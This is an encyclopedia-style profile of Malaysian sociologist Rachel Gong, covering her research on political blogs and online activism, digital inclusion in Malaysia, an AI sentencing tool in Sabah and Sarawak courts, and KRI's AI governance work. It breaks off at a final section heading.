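# Rachel Gong: Career and Research at Khazanah Research Institute

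## Education and academic research on blogs and online activism, to 2015

Rachel Gong is a Malaysian sociologist who researches how digital technologies affect society and how public policy should respond. She is an associate director of research at Khazanah Research Institute (KRI) in Kuala Lumpur, where she leads the digital policy team, according to the institute's biography, *Dr Rachel Gong*. KRI is a non-profit body that studies national problems, such as household incomes, food and housing, and recommends policies to improve Malaysians' well-being. On Think Tanks, a directory of policy institutes, lists KRI's founder as Khazanah Nasional, Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund. KRI has no governmental powers, so recommendations from Gong's team take effect only if a ministry, regulator or company acts on them.

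The finance ministry's holding body, Minister of Finance Incorporated, owns all but one share in Khazanah Nasional, the fund that founded KRI, according to *Khazanah Nasional Berhad*, a profile by IFSWF, the international association of sovereign wealth funds. When the fund announced the institute in November 2013, The Star's *Charon Mokhzani to lead Khazanah Research Institute* (2013) reported that KRI would be separate from the fund's in-house research division, which dated from 2004, and would study broader national issues as well as those related to the fund. Khazanah Nasional's *Khazanah Research Institute* dates its establishment to February 2014. In *About Us*, KRI claims complete analytical independence and says that government and opposition parties both refer to its research. In *How We Work*, it promises strict protocols against conflicts of interest. Neither statement names a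 funder or gives a budget. KRI may well be independent, but outsiders have to judge that mostly from what it publishes.

Most of Gong's work at Khazanah Research Institute (KRI) concerns digital inclusion and digital governance. The aim of digital inclusion is for everyone to be able to get online and benefit from it, whatever their income, location, skills or disability. UN DESA's *Digital Inclusion* argues for this on the grounds that people now need a connection to work, learn and reach basic services such as health care. Digital governance means the laws, institutions and norms that decide how data and digital technologies, including AI, are used. On governance, KRI's *Digital Rights as Part of Malaysia's Digital Transformation* stresses data security and personal privacy. Gong built the institute's digital research on both themes, beginning with *#NetworkedNation*, written with Nazihah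 Muhamad Noor and Ahmad Ashraf Ahmad Shaharudin.

Gong trained as a sociologist, and her early research was on elections and activism. She graduated summa cum laude from Princeton University, though KRI's biography doesn't list her subject or graduation year. She received her doctorate in sociology from Stanford University in 2015 with the dissertation *Clicking the captives free*. Her primary advisor was Doug McAdam, a scholar of social movements, and Tomás Jiménez and Paolo Parigi also advised her. The dissertation's copyright line gives her full name, Rachel Hui Ngee Gong, which helps distinguish her from other researchers called Rachel Gong.

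### Candidates' blogs and a controlled press

The earliest of these studies, "Internet Politics and State Media Control: Candidate Weblogs in Malaysia", examines the blogs that election candidates kept in a country where the state tightly controlled newspapers and broadcasting. Gong presented it on 7 December 2009 at CPRsouth, a communication policy conference, in Negombo, Sri Lanka. The journal *Sociological Perspectives* published it in 2011.

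In that setting, a blog can do more for a politician than it can where the press is free and a blog is one channel among many. In *The Networked Electorate*, published the same year that Gong gave her paper, Tang (2009) argued that opposition politicians in Malaysia and Singapore have trouble campaigning at all, because newspapers, television and radio have traditionally carried most of what voters learn and an ordinary person cannot afford to start a rival. A blog costs almost nothing and does not need an editor's approval.

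Malaysia's government controlled the press mainly through laws restricting what newspapers could print and through the ownership of most papers by a small group friendly to the ruling coalition, Barisan Nasional (National Front), according to Mustafa K. Anuar's *Politics and the Media in Malaysia* (2005). Mustafa examined mainstream and Chinese-language coverage of the March 2004 general election, which the coalition won, and found that it overwhelmingly favoured the coalition. However, observers have traditionally regarded the Chinese-language and English-language papers as less biased than the Malay-language ones, according to *Strategic Censorship in a Hybrid Authoritarian Regime*, and independent news sites had given dissidents an outlet for some years. That article cites Gong's work among research on online outlets for opposition views. Bloggers still faced legal action, and in January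 2007 a news group and several media executives sued bloggers for libel.

In the general election of March 2008, the coalition kept power but lost the two-thirds majority it had long held in parliament. OpenNet Initiative, a research project on internet censorship, contrasted the coalition's three websites with a reported 7,500 or more opposition sites and blogs, and attributed the opposition's reliance on the internet to the long censorship of the mainstream media. Seneviratne (2008), in *Bloggers On Opposition Benches*, counted five bloggers among the new opposition members of parliament. Jeff Ooi, a former advertising copywriter already well known abroad for his blog, won a seat in Penang, and Tony Pua won one in suburban Petaling Jaya by more than 19,000 votes.

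These counts do not establish that blogs won those seats. The figure of seven thousand websites shows how much the opposition published, but little about how many undecided voters read it. A list of winners who blogged omits the bloggers who lost and the winners who never blogged. A candidate's party and district could also affect both blogging and the result. A candidate in a well-connected suburb had more reason to blog than one in a remote district, and the suburb might have swung to the opposition anyway. Measuring the effect of a blog requires comparing candidates who were otherwise alike.

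Hah Foong Lian's *Power Games*, a book on political blogging in Malaysian national elections, grew out of a doctoral thesis at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The Canterbury thesis *New media and old politics* found that, in the same election, blogging let opposition politicians mobilise supporters, promote candidates and spread news of campaign events. But blogging appealed less to politicians once the official campaign began, and the blogosphere partly reproduced the country's existing elites and political culture. If candidates blogged less while voters were deciding, a blog was probably most useful in the months or years before, when it could build a name for someone the newspapers ignored, which would fit Ooi's case rather well.

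### Online ties and private acts

Gong's next published study moved from politicians to people who had largely given up on conventional politics. She wrote *From grassroots to digital ties* (Parigi and Gong, 2014), published in the *Journal of Consumer Culture*, with Paolo Parigi, who advised her doctorate. They studied political consumerism, which means pressing for social change through what one buys, grows or does without. They asked whether acquaintances made mainly online could strengthen a person's commitment to such a movement.

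Many people at the time would have doubted it. In a 2010 essay in *The New Yorker*, Malcolm Gladwell argued that social media were poorly suited to risky activism because they rely on weak ties between near-strangers, while such activism needs strong ties between friends. Part of his evidence was research on the American civil rights movement by McAdam, under whom Gong was studying for her doctorate.

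Parigi and Gong used data from an online survey of users of Transition US's social website. Transition US is a grassroots organisation, and its site was on Ning, a service for building custom social networks. Over half of the respondents had some experience of political activism. They were dissatisfied with rallies and other traditional forms of participation, and preferred cooperative, non-confrontational projects such as local gardening. They rated community organising as the most effective route to social change and gave connections with local government a low priority.

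Parigi and Gong's main result is that respondents who had formed "digital ties" with other activists on the site were significantly more likely than those without such ties to have changed their consumption in line with the movement's goals. They explain that these ties provide an audience. In their account, an otherwise unnoticed household decision, such as growing vegetables or no longer buying a product, becomes a contribution to a common effort when online contacts who care about such things hear of it, and the person can come to see it as a public act. They suggest that digital ties share some characteristics of strong ties and can play part of the role that close friendships play in other movements, even between people who have never met.

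The paper presents the audience explanation as an interpretation of the survey result. The correlation is consistent with that explanation, but it would also appear if the causation ran the other way. People who have already changed how they live have more to talk about on a site like this and more reason to look for company there, so commitment could produce the ties. A single survey cannot separate the two possibilities. Researchers would have to follow new members over time to see whether the ties or the changes came first, or vary how visible members' actions were to each other. The respondents had also joined the movement's own website, so they are a poor guide to how online contacts affect less interested people.

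### The anti-trafficking dissertation

In her dissertation, Gong applied similar questions to the movement against human trafficking, the trade in people for forced labour or sexual exploitation. The dissertation's three papers examine how the movement's activists used the web. The movement is a hard test for online activism because most supporters will never knowingly meet a trafficked person, and it isn't obvious how they can help one online.

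Gong began with the activists' websites and strategies, combining quantitative data from the web with interviews. She framed her research in terms of structure and agency, the sociological concepts for how far established rules and expectations shape what people do and how far people choose for themselves. The web was useful for studying this because it had few rules yet. An organisation planning a street march can follow long-established customs for permits, banners and speeches, but one opening a social media account around 2010 had much less to copy and had to work out what the account was for while running it.

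The second paper, *Indignation, Inspiration, and Interaction on the Internet* (2015), is about emotion work, which is activists' effort to raise and steer shared feelings. Gong presented it at a conference on technology in social services, then published it in the *Journal of Technology in Human Services*. Movements have usually done emotion work in person. Her summary of the paper, *Online activism*, gives the example of black churches in the civil rights movement, where people gathered in one room and turned concern into collective action. Gong asked whether online interaction could produce feelings strong enough to do the same.

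Gong identified several techniques from interviews with activists. One was to make statistics personal. Slavery Footprint, an interactive website, asks visitors about their possessions and estimates how many forced labourers helped make them, giving each visitor a personal figure instead of a global total. Gong uses the term "moral shock" for the result, which is outrage that makes a person want to act, combined with some sense of personal responsibility. Outrage alone can leave people feeling helpless, so activists also told hopeful stories. Survivors' accounts showed that rescue and recovery were possible. The story of Vivienne Harr, a Californian girl who sold lemonade to raise money against child slavery, showed readers that someone with no power had found a way to act.

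The activists also talked with their supporters, thanking them and acknowledging what they had done, which rewarded participation and built a sense of shared identity. Activists working in the field drew encouragement from these exchanges with users at home, an effect nobody had planned. This is probably the finding that best suits the article's method, because activists can describe their own morale first-hand but are less reliable sources on what a stranger felt on reading a survivor's story or did the following month.

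That limit matters most for the boldest claim in Gong's summary. She credits small online actions with two advantages. They can spread across networks and build into a powerful collective statement, as the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #JeSuisCharlie did, and they can work as "gateway activism", drawing people into deeper involvement. Anyone can check the spread by counting posts. Gong words the gateway claim carefully, saying that small actions "could potentially" lead to deeper engagement.

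The caution is justified, because nothing in these studies shows that it happens. Testing it would require following people who clicked, shared or signed something and comparing their later behaviour with that of similar people who had not. Interviews with organisers cannot provide this comparison, because organisers hear from the supporters who stayed and not from those who clicked once and left. The Transition US survey comes closer, since it asked participants about their own behaviour, but more than half of its respondents already had experience of activism, so many of them had become involved in some other way. Clicking might instead make people feel they have done their duty, so that they give less afterwards. Both effects may well occur, in different people, and then the practical question for a campaign is which kind of person it mostly attracts.

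In the third paper, later published as "Going Viral", a 2019 chapter in the book *Communicating for Social Change*, Gong asked what activists could reasonably expect the web to achieve. Again using interviews, she identified three goals well suited to digital activism: engaging users, raising funds, and changing individual behaviour, such as by persuading people to buy from ethical producers. Activists arrived at these goals only after using the tools and noticing what the tools were good for.

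Gong explains the process by two kinds of uncertainty. At first, nobody knew what a successful web presence looked like, so organisations could not set sensible targets. Then, once a campaign began to spread, they lost much of their control over it because users decided what to pass on and in what form. The Ice Bucket Challenge of summer 2014, which the chapter mentions, is an extreme example. People poured iced water over themselves, donated to the ALS Association, an American charity for a fatal nerve disease, and challenged a few friends to do the same. The charity reported donations of more than $100 million during the campaign, a total no charity could have planned for.

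Gong meant the list of goals as groundwork for measuring what digital activism achieves. Money is easy to count. User engagement is too, but it is hard to interpret, since a view may reflect concern or a few seconds of curiosity. Campaigns cannot see most purchases. An organisation could also do well on all three goals without achieving the movement's real purpose of reducing the number of people in forced labour. Activists believed that their web presence mattered and kept investing in it, but this is rather weak evidence of results. The list leaves out changing the law, although the chapter refers to Proposition 35, an anti-trafficking measure on the California ballot in 2012. The Transition US respondents had also put little weight on dealing with government. Gong's academic research was largely about people who tried to change society without going through the state, whereas her main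 readers at KRI would be the people who run the state.

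## Starting digital policy research at KRI, 2015 to early 2023

No public source says when Gong joined KRI or what she did between finishing her doctorate in 2015 and her first work there. The earliest dated KRI publication that credits her is *Time to Care* (2019), a study of unpaid care work, such as cooking and looking after children, which lists her among five contributors. *Time to Care* argues that nobody counts this work properly, so policymakers underestimate it and attend to other things. KRI ran a pilot time-use survey, which records how people spend their day, to show how the work could be counted. Gong soon made much the same criticism of internet statistics.

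Her first known title at KRI is Senior Research Associate, which she held when she wrote a blog post for the London School of Economics (LSE) in late 2020. *Surveillance and Privacy During COVID-19 and the Next Normal* (2021), a webinar notice from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, includes a speaker's biography that mentions her earlier research on social housing and care work. *Decent Shelter for the Urban Poor*, a later KRI report on public housing by Ismail, Ho and colleagues, also lists her as a contributor. She was still a Senior Research Associate in April 2022, when the radio station BFM 89.9 interviewed her for *Big Picture Policies To Bridge Digital Divide* (2022).

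### Digital policy in the pandemic

Malaysia went into lockdown on 18 March 2020 under the Movement Control Order. Four weeks later, Gong (2020), in *Coping with Covid-19*, identified five areas where digital policy needed work: internet infrastructure and the digital divide; the digital economy and its platforms; surveillance and contact tracing; transparency, misinformation and open data; and cybersecurity. Her main claim was that the lockdown had shown that fast, stable internet access was an essential service, and that the government should treat it as a public utility, like water or electricity.

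On infrastructure, Gong noted that Malaysia had 129 broadband subscriptions for every 100 people, but most were for mobile SIM cards. Fixed broadband, which reaches the home by cable, had a penetration rate of only 8%, though it was much faster, with average download speeds of about 79 megabits per second (Mbps) against 23 for mobile. Gong thought this mattered most for schoolchildren. She cited American research in which students without fixed broadband or a computer at home did worse than those with broadband, and recommended procuring devices for poor and rural students. The American comparison is weaker than it looks, because families without broadband also tend to lack other things that help at school. Even so, it is hard to write an essay on a phone.

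Gong wanted small businesses to move onto e-commerce sites quickly, since only 37.8% of Malaysian enterprises had any web presence in 2017. She suggested that the government work with existing companies such as Grab, the ride-hailing and delivery firm, instead of building its own platforms. She also warned that a few private platforms could gain a monopolistic foothold that would be hard to undo, a risk that grows as more businesses move onto them. She wanted a larger role for "public interest technologists", experts who study how technology affects the public, and suggested that a digital action council drawn from several sectors might advise on digital policy. Such a council could identify an emerging monopoly, but stopping it would require a regulator with legal powers.

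On contact tracing, she accepted that health authorities might need to track infections by phone, but worried that the system could later be used to track migrant workers. She recommended keeping personal data on the individual's own device as far as possible, with independent oversight and enforceable rules, partly because people would not install an app they did not trust. She wrote that an app would be ineffective if less than 60% of the population installed it. This seems too absolute, since an app on fewer phones would still detect some contacts.

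Gong pointed out that most of the rise in reported cybercrime had come before the lockdown. Reports in March 2020 were 82.5% higher than a year earlier but only 10% higher than in February. She added that a large increase in scams during the lockdown was still plausible because most fraud goes unreported.

In the LSE post, Gong returned to infrastructure and examined how the government's emergency measures had worked. Average mobile download speeds had fallen from 13.7 Mbps in early February to 8.8 Mbps in late March as people stayed at home. The regulator required providers to deliver at least 1 Mbps at least 80% of the time, and every provider had met this standard in 2019. A provider could meet it and still leave a family unable to hold a video lesson and a work meeting at the same time. Gong suggested raising the minimum speed.

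The government had also arranged for phone companies to give subscribers free data, generally one gigabyte a day. Some subscribers received it automatically, while others had to ask. Some of the data could be used only during office hours, which didn't help parents who looked after children by day and worked at night, or students who watched recorded lectures in the evening. A second stimulus package removed the time limits but restricted the data to selected "productivity" services, excluding Facebook and YouTube, where broadcasters often carried press conferences and news. Gong objected that limiting how much data people got and how they could use it could entrench digital inequalities, because it restricted what underserved communities could reach online even when they nominally had internet access.

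### Meaningful connectivity

Meaningful connectivity is internet access good enough, in speed, device, cost and user skill, for a person to do what they need online. Gong's discussion paper *Digital Inclusion: Assessing Meaningful Internet Connectivity in Malaysia* examined it from the demand side, that is, from the perspective of users rather than the companies that build networks. She measured access as the share of people and households with internet connections, affordability as the price of data, and application as what people did online.

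As of 2019, 90% of households used the internet, mostly through mobile plans on smartphones. The age gap was closing, but the gender gap was widening. Communication, socialising and media were the most popular activities, and about half of users also worked, banked or shopped online.

The most useful finding is probably that subscription rates for both fixed and mobile broadband rose with median household income even though data was affordable. If price were the only obstacle, cheap data should have removed much of that pattern. Poorer households may be unable to buy a laptop or may live where the signal is bad, or a price that is low for the average family may still be high for them. The correlation doesn't show which of these matters most, but it does give a reason to doubt that cheaper data alone would close the gap. Gong accordingly listed subsidies for devices among six areas for research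 and policy. The others were treating access as a public utility, measuring more meaningful things, promoting fixed broadband, updating legal codes and getting the fundamentals right first, which meant that the government should deal with digital literacy, privacy and safety before rushing on to automation, AI and 5G.

Her three measures do not cover the whole definition. Prices and subscription rates do not measure whether a connection is reliable enough for a video call, and a count of households online does not distinguish a family with three laptops from one sharing a phone. The statistics that official bodies collected partly limited Gong, which is presumably why better measurement is on her list.

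She made this point to the Economic Planning Unit, the government's central planning agency, in a briefing on 6 December 2022. The unit was beginning its midterm review of the Twelfth Malaysia Plan, the national development plan for 2021 to 2025. By then the headline figures were very good. Gong reported that 4G covered 95.8% of populated areas and that 96% of households had internet access. The gender gap had also started to narrow, as women rose from 41% of internet users in 2018 to 46% in 2020.

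The figures on computers and skills were less encouraging. The briefing appears to report that 76% of rural households had access to a computer, compared with 91% of urban ones. If so, about a quarter of rural households had no computer, though nearly all of the country's households were online. The briefing also appears to report that 52% of individuals were comfortable making presentation slides. That is a fair indicator of ordinary office skills, although it covers only one skill and people may misjudge their own ability.

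Measurements of network speed varied by source. The official average was 52.5 Mbps in the third quarter of 2022, above the government's year-end target of 35 Mbps. Ookla, which runs the Speedtest app, reported an average of 32.8 Mbps in October, below the target. The two may have tested different connections in different places, so both could be right, but a planner who saw only the official figure would conclude that no more work was needed. Fixed broadband rates were also hard to compare. The penetration rate was now 46.4%, compared with 8% in Gong's 2020 article, but much of the difference comes from dividing by premises instead of people, since one cable serves a whole household.

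Coverage figures also describe places, and show little about whether people in a particular house can get online. Gong returned to this problem in July 2023. *Connecting the Last Mile* (Gong, 2023) reported that Malaysia had 96% coverage and more mobile subscriptions than people, but that service was poor in many areas, and people in remote communities could still struggle to get online at home even with a working smartphone. Hills and scattered populations make cables and towers expensive there, so the last few per cent of coverage cost far more per person than the rest.

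Gong recommended that the planners design online public services that work together and are easy to use, while keeping offline alternatives; teach the public about privacy and scams; revise regulations to suit digital processes; and measure users' experience better, giving researchers access to samples of the underlying data. The last recommendation would cost the least and may be the most valuable, because without such data outsiders can only cite the government's averages. The briefing gave Gong an audience with the people who write the national plan, but it is not evidence that they changed anything as a result.

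### *#NetworkedNation*

By the time of the briefing, Gong could draw on the book *#NetworkedNation*, which she edited and KRI published in June 2021. It was based on papers that KRI had issued between September 2020 and April 2021 and then revised. One of her two co-authors, Nazihah Muhamad Noor, had also worked on *Time to Care*. The book credits a team of ten researchers and interns.

Four of the eight chapters are on digital inclusion. The first is Gong's connectivity paper, and the second is on the quality of mobile broadband. The third covers platform work, which people find or manage through an app or website, and how digital access and skills affect the search for jobs. The fourth covers the difficulties firms have in adopting digital technology.

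Gong discussed the firms again in two interviews with the Tech For Good Institute, a Southeast Asian research organisation. *How Malaysia Can Realise the Promise of Digital Transformation* gives her title by then as KRI's Deputy Director of Research. In the other, *Supporting Digital Economic Activities in Malaysia*, she noted that small businesses were still behind in adopting digital tools. They make up 97.4% of Malaysian establishments and provide nearly half of all jobs, but only 53.9% were online in 2019. A national strategy that mostly helps large companies digitalise would therefore miss about half the workforce.

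The other four chapters are on governance. Ashraf Shaharudin, the other co-author, wrote about open government data, meaning official data that anyone may use. Gong, Shenyi Chua and Hui San Chiam covered personal privacy and surveillance. Gregory Ho Wai Son and Emir Izat Abdul Rashid classified kinds of false and misleading information, and Claire Lim and Gong examined an AI system for recommending criminal sentences.

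Across these subjects, Gong and colleagues argue that digital policy should serve social wellbeing and human rights as well as economic growth. They call this a "digital society mindset" and say that technical solutions alone will not be enough. Hardly anyone would disagree with that in general, but it is harder to apply when efficiency and fairness conflict and a government has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Faster and more uniform sentencing is one such case, so Lim and Gong's chapter is the best test of the book's approach.

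### AI sentencing in Sabah and Sarawak

In January 2020 David Wong, the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, announced a trial of AI in sentencing. People often complained that courts gave different sentences for similar crimes, and Wong hoped the software would make sentencing more consistent, according to Disruptive Tech Asia's *East Malaysia to use AI in courts* (2020). A magistrate's court in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, first used the software in February. The trial covered drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act 1952 and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code, The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported.

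Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the state government, developed the tool with the judiciary and built it into the courts' electronic case system. The court enters facts about the offence and the offender, and an algorithm recommends a sentence based on how courts sentenced comparable cases in the past. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) lists the facts that courts enter in a later version of the tool: age, nationality, occupation, marital status, criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of the drug. The judge decides whether to follow the recommendation.

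Lim and Gong's study first appeared in 2020, while the trial was still new. One of their concerns was that the developer had trained the algorithm only on cases from 2014 to 2019, which they thought "somewhat limited" compared with the large databases used in similar projects abroad (Chandran, 2022, *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*). Five years of cases from two thinly populated states may include very few that closely resemble the one before the court, especially for a crime as varied as rape.

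Lim and Gong were also worried about bias. The developer had removed race from the variables, which they considered valuable but insufficient. Removing race is not enough because an algorithm can still use variables that correlate with it, and in Malaysia nationality and occupation are obvious candidates. If judges had been harsher on some groups in the past, the system could learn to repeat this through those variables. Its recommendations would then be consistent, as Wong had asked, but they would make an old unfairness look like a neutral calculation. Deleting the race variable also makes the problem harder to detect, unless somebody keeps a separate record of race and checks the recommendations against it.

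In the cases KRI analysed, judges followed the tool's recommendation a third of the time. In some of the other cases they gave a lighter sentence because of mitigating factors, and in some a heavier one because they thought the recommendation too weak a deterrent. This somewhat eases the fear that judges would simply follow the tool's recommendations. But the tool is meant to make sentencing more consistent, and it will not do much for consistency if judges overrule it two times in three, in both directions.

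Even with a low rate of agreement, the tool may have influenced sentences. In one Kota Kinabalu case from 2020, a defendant had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The system recommended ten months in prison, the magistrate imposed twelve to deter others, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. This counts as a departure from the recommendation, but the magistrate may well have started from ten months and adjusted upwards. To measure the tool's effect, researchers would need to estimate what magistrates would have done without it, for instance by comparing sentences for similar offences in courts with and without the software.

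Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, thought the main danger was the AI's influence on magistrates. He told Chandran that it "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates might accept its answer without question. Ismail also thought its use was unconstitutional because the Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for it. After one of his clients received the sentence the AI recommended for a minor drug offence, he appealed it as too harsh.

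The judiciary has consistently said that the tool only advises. Wong called it a guideline, and Malaysia told the United Nations human rights office that it was non-binding. In *Artificial intelligence is helping courts in Sabah decide jail time*, Ker (2020) similarly argued that the technology could be useful so long as judges treated its output as one consideration among others. The developer said it had held consultations and dealt with some of the concerns. These replies partly answer the constitutional objection, since a human being still passes the sentence, but they do not resolve Lim and Gong's points about data and bias. Bad advice can do harm even if it is not binding, and a defendant who does not know how the system reached its figure will find it hard to challenge.

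In July 2021, a month after *#NetworkedNation* came out, the Federal Court's registrar announced that the courts were going ahead with a phased extension of the AI system to lower courts across Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live. In Kuala Lumpur it covered 20 types of crime. The Bar Council, which represents lawyers, complained that it had received no guidelines and been given no chance to collect criminal lawyers' views. The extended system still drew on past cases from Sabah and Sarawak, so the narrow data that had concerned Lim and Gong now affected far more defendants. As of July 2026, Malaysia had no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings. Gong returned to the broader question of rules for AI in a 2025 report.

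### Digital rights

In January 2023 Gong connected the two halves of the book in the article *Digital Rights as Part of Malaysia's Digital Transformation*. She defines digital rights as human rights in the internet era and argues that governments can protect them through policies that put digital inclusion first. In her view, those policies should follow the principles of inclusive design, centring the user's experience, good governance and prioritising the public interest. As a first step, she asks policymakers and developers to engage more closely with people whose rights they often overlook, including persons with disabilities, migrants and marginalised minorities.

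The four principles are broad enough that a ministry could claim to follow them without changing much, but they are more demanding when applied to a particular system. Under the first two, the phone companies would have asked night-time workers and students about the free data before limiting it to office hours. Good governance would have meant giving criminal lawyers guidelines and a chance to comment before courts in Kuala Lumpur began using the sentencing tool. The public interest is the hardest to apply, because the judges who wanted consistent sentences and the lawyers who wanted more discretion both believed they were serving it.

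## Research on AI governance in Malaysia, April 2023 to early 2025

In January 2023 Gong asked Malaysian policymakers to protect people's rights online. Three months later she turned to a harder part of the problem, the government's limited control over the foreign companies that own much of the technology Malaysians use. In *Digital Governance*, Gong and Tan (2023) argued that these companies have too much influence over how people adopt digital tools and give up data in the "Majority World", the countries outside the wealthy West where most people live.

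Jun-E Tan, a senior research associate at Khazanah Research Institute, became Gong's main co-author on AI. According to *Jun-E Tan*, a profile by the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, she studies digital rights and AI governance in Southeast Asia. In *Imagining the AI We Want*, published before the two wrote together, Tan (2020) criticised most AI ethics guidelines as narrow, technical, without legal force, and the work of small, privileged groups. Gong and Tan raised the same objection in the 2023 article. They preferred the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, because it covers effects on society as a whole.

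Gong and Tan illustrated the companies' reach with an experiment by the reporter Kashmir Hill, who tried in 2019 to live without Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft and found her daily routines extremely difficult. Chinese companies were expanding too, with their government's support. Southeast Asia has large technology companies of its own, such as Grab and GoTo, but many such companies take capital from the investment arms of American and Chinese technology companies. In the 2023 article, Gong and Tan were warier about whose interests these firms serve than Gong had been in 2020, when she wanted the government to work with Grab.

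The United States, the European Union and China had all begun to restrain technology companies, but each was acting in its own interests. Malaysia mostly buys its technology and rarely helps write the rules, so it stands to lose if American and Chinese standards split. Gong and Tan did not expect companies to regulate themselves either, and pointed out that Microsoft and Twitter had recently dismantled their ethics teams. They looked instead to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on shared principles for digital technology, and sent proposals on data and AI to its public consultation.

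They wanted companies to collect only the data needed for a stated purpose, delete it within a fixed period and switch on the strictest privacy settings by default. They also wanted global standards for data that often escapes regulation, including government census, tax and health records, and "behavioural surplus", the by-products of using a service, such as when and where somebody ran a search. Their most demanding proposal was that software should work fully without personal data. A ride-hailing app can't do that because the driver has to know where the passenger is, but the company could delete the location after the trip.

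Gong and Tan thought that AI regulators had concentrated on harm to individuals and neglected harm to society. A social media algorithm that promotes divisive posts may not harm any one user much, but it can damage trust between groups. They proposed impact assessments that cover such effects, both where developers build a system and where an institution uses it. They also proposed a binding global framework and an independent fund, paid for by stronger states and large companies, to help underrepresented communities take part in making the rules.

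The most powerful states and companies would have to pay for the fund and accept the limits. Small countries can ask them to, but have little to bargain with unless they act together. UN members adopted the compact in September 2024, but it is not legally binding.

### The 2024 roundtable and the National AI Office

In 2024 KRI began studying what Malaysia could do about AI domestically. By the time it held a roundtable on its preliminary findings in Kuala Lumpur on 27 August, it had interviewed more than 20 people with a stake in AI, according to *KRI Suggests Govt Establish Central National AI Agency* (2024), by the national news agency Bernama. The 36 participants were independent experts and people from government, business, universities and civil society, according to KRI's *Roundtable Discussion on Artificial Intelligence Impact and Governance (AIIG)* (2024).

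KRI's main proposal was a central national AI agency. Participants generally agreed that government bodies were running many AI projects with little knowledge of each other's work, which wasted money and staff. The agency would coordinate these projects, carry out the national AI strategy, connect experts and inform the public about AI's effects. Gong had suggested a similar body, a digital action council, early in the pandemic.

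*Navigating Malaysia's AI Future* (Tan, 2024) reported that the participants supported the idea but disagreed about whether the agency should also oversee regulation. An agency that promotes AI may regulate it too leniently, but ministries may ignore an agency that has no legal powers.

KRI also asked attendees two poll questions. Of the 31 who answered the first, 25 preferred standards to laws as the main instrument of AI governance. Of the 30 who answered the second, 23 preferred separate rules for each sector, such as finance or health care, to one general law like the European Union's AI Act. Tan warned that the sample was not representative and that the choices were not really either-or. The warning matters most for the first question, because some attendees worked for companies that a law would bind.

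The Cabinet approved a National AI Office that autumn, and the Digital Ministry expected it to start work in late 2024. The timing makes it doubtful that the government was following KRI's advice. By 12 September, 16 days after the roundtable, the ministry was promising details of the office for the following week, according to a New Straits Times report that Tan cites. Governments seldom design a new office in two weeks, so the plan was probably well advanced before KRI made its proposal in public. KRI may still have discussed the idea with officials earlier, for example in its interviews.

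Gong also spoke about digital policy outside KRI. The 2024 Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum listed her as a speaker, as did Smart Cities Asia, a conference on urban technology, in an undated profile.

### The January 2025 report

KRI published the full study, *AI Governance in Malaysia*, on 28 January 2025. Tan was the lead author, with Gong, Khoo Wei Yang and Nik Syafiah Anis Nik Sharifulden as co-authors. The study sorts AI risks into three kinds: being left behind by adopting AI too slowly, unintended harm from unsafe AI, and malicious use.

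The extracts in The Edge Malaysia's *Clarity on AI's impact crucial for governance framework* (2025) divide unintended harm into accidents and structural harm. An accident is a fault in a particular system, such as a driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian or a model that reproduces the prejudices in its training data. Structural harm can occur even when every system works as intended, because AI changes the labour market, the use of natural resources and the balance of power between groups. Testing a product before release can catch many accidents, but it won't show how wages change when thousands of firms buy it.

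The report's most original idea is to separate risks inherent in AI from problems caused by a country's lack of readiness for it. AI readiness is how well policymakers, firms and the public are prepared to adopt AI and handle its risks. Tan and colleagues divide it into governance, capabilities, education and resources. For example, a convincing fake video is a risk inherent in AI. Failures of readiness make the harm worse, such as when the people who receive the video have never heard of such fakes and the police have nobody who can trace it.

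This distinction is useful for Malaysia because it imports most of its AI. It has little influence over how a foreign company trains a model, but it can train its own police and teach its own public. The two sides overlap in places, however. A country falls behind largely because its firms lack the money, skills or rules to adopt AI, and the paper classes all of those as readiness. Being left behind, the first category of risk, might therefore have fitted better under readiness.

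Tan and colleagues also identify five challenges for AI governance in Malaysia: poor coordination, limited state capacity, complicated regulatory frameworks, the need to balance innovation with regulation, and external factors outside the country's control. Data sharing is one area of poor coordination. Malaysia has a National Data Sharing Policy, but they found that its governance structures still discouraged public bodies and private companies from exchanging information.

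The six recommendations follow fairly directly from these challenges. Tan and colleagues want the government to coordinate existing projects, help make global rules, build a flexible regulatory framework, strengthen data governance, improve understanding of AI among experts and the public, and support independent research and oversight. They add that all of this requires funding.

The most concrete recommendation, on oversight, includes collecting data on harm from AI and on high-risk uses of AI by the government and large corporations. The AI sentencing tool that Gong had studied with Claire Lim would clearly belong in this data. Gong had been asking for better official data since her work on internet access. The case for it is stronger here because a country can't tell which safeguards it needs without a record of AI failures.

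Interviews suit parts of this study well, because officials know which ministries refuse to share data and a survey of the public would not uncover that. Interviews can also raise points that the researchers had not planned to ask about. The researchers say the distinction between risk and readiness came out of what people told them. But interviews with about two dozen people cannot show how often AI harms Malaysians, which kind of risk is the largest, or whether a central office would improve coordination. The roundtable is not an independent check either, since KRI called it to discuss findings from the interviews and presented its own proposal for an agency there.

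The interviewees' preferences also affected how strict the advice was. In the companion article *Finding the Right Balance*, Tan and Nik Sharifulden (2025) recommended a "softer approach" for now, possibly followed by tighter laws, and noted that most of the people KRI consulted wanted light regulation. They argued that too many rules could leave Malaysia behind, while too few would expose it to accidents and abuse. If Malaysia did pass a general AI law, they favoured a short framework act, with separate sectoral rules and standards that officials could update without returning to parliament. This would let the rules keep up with the technology, but parliament would scrutinise them less.

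This advice is milder than that of the 2023 article, in which Gong and Tan called for stringent, binding controls and doubted that voluntary ethics would work. The two positions are compatible if the binding rules are for the global companies that develop AI and the softer ones are for Malaysian firms that use it. But the 2023 objection to self-regulation also applies to Malaysian firms, such as banks, if careful systems cost more than careless ones and nobody checks.

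### Present risks and superintelligence

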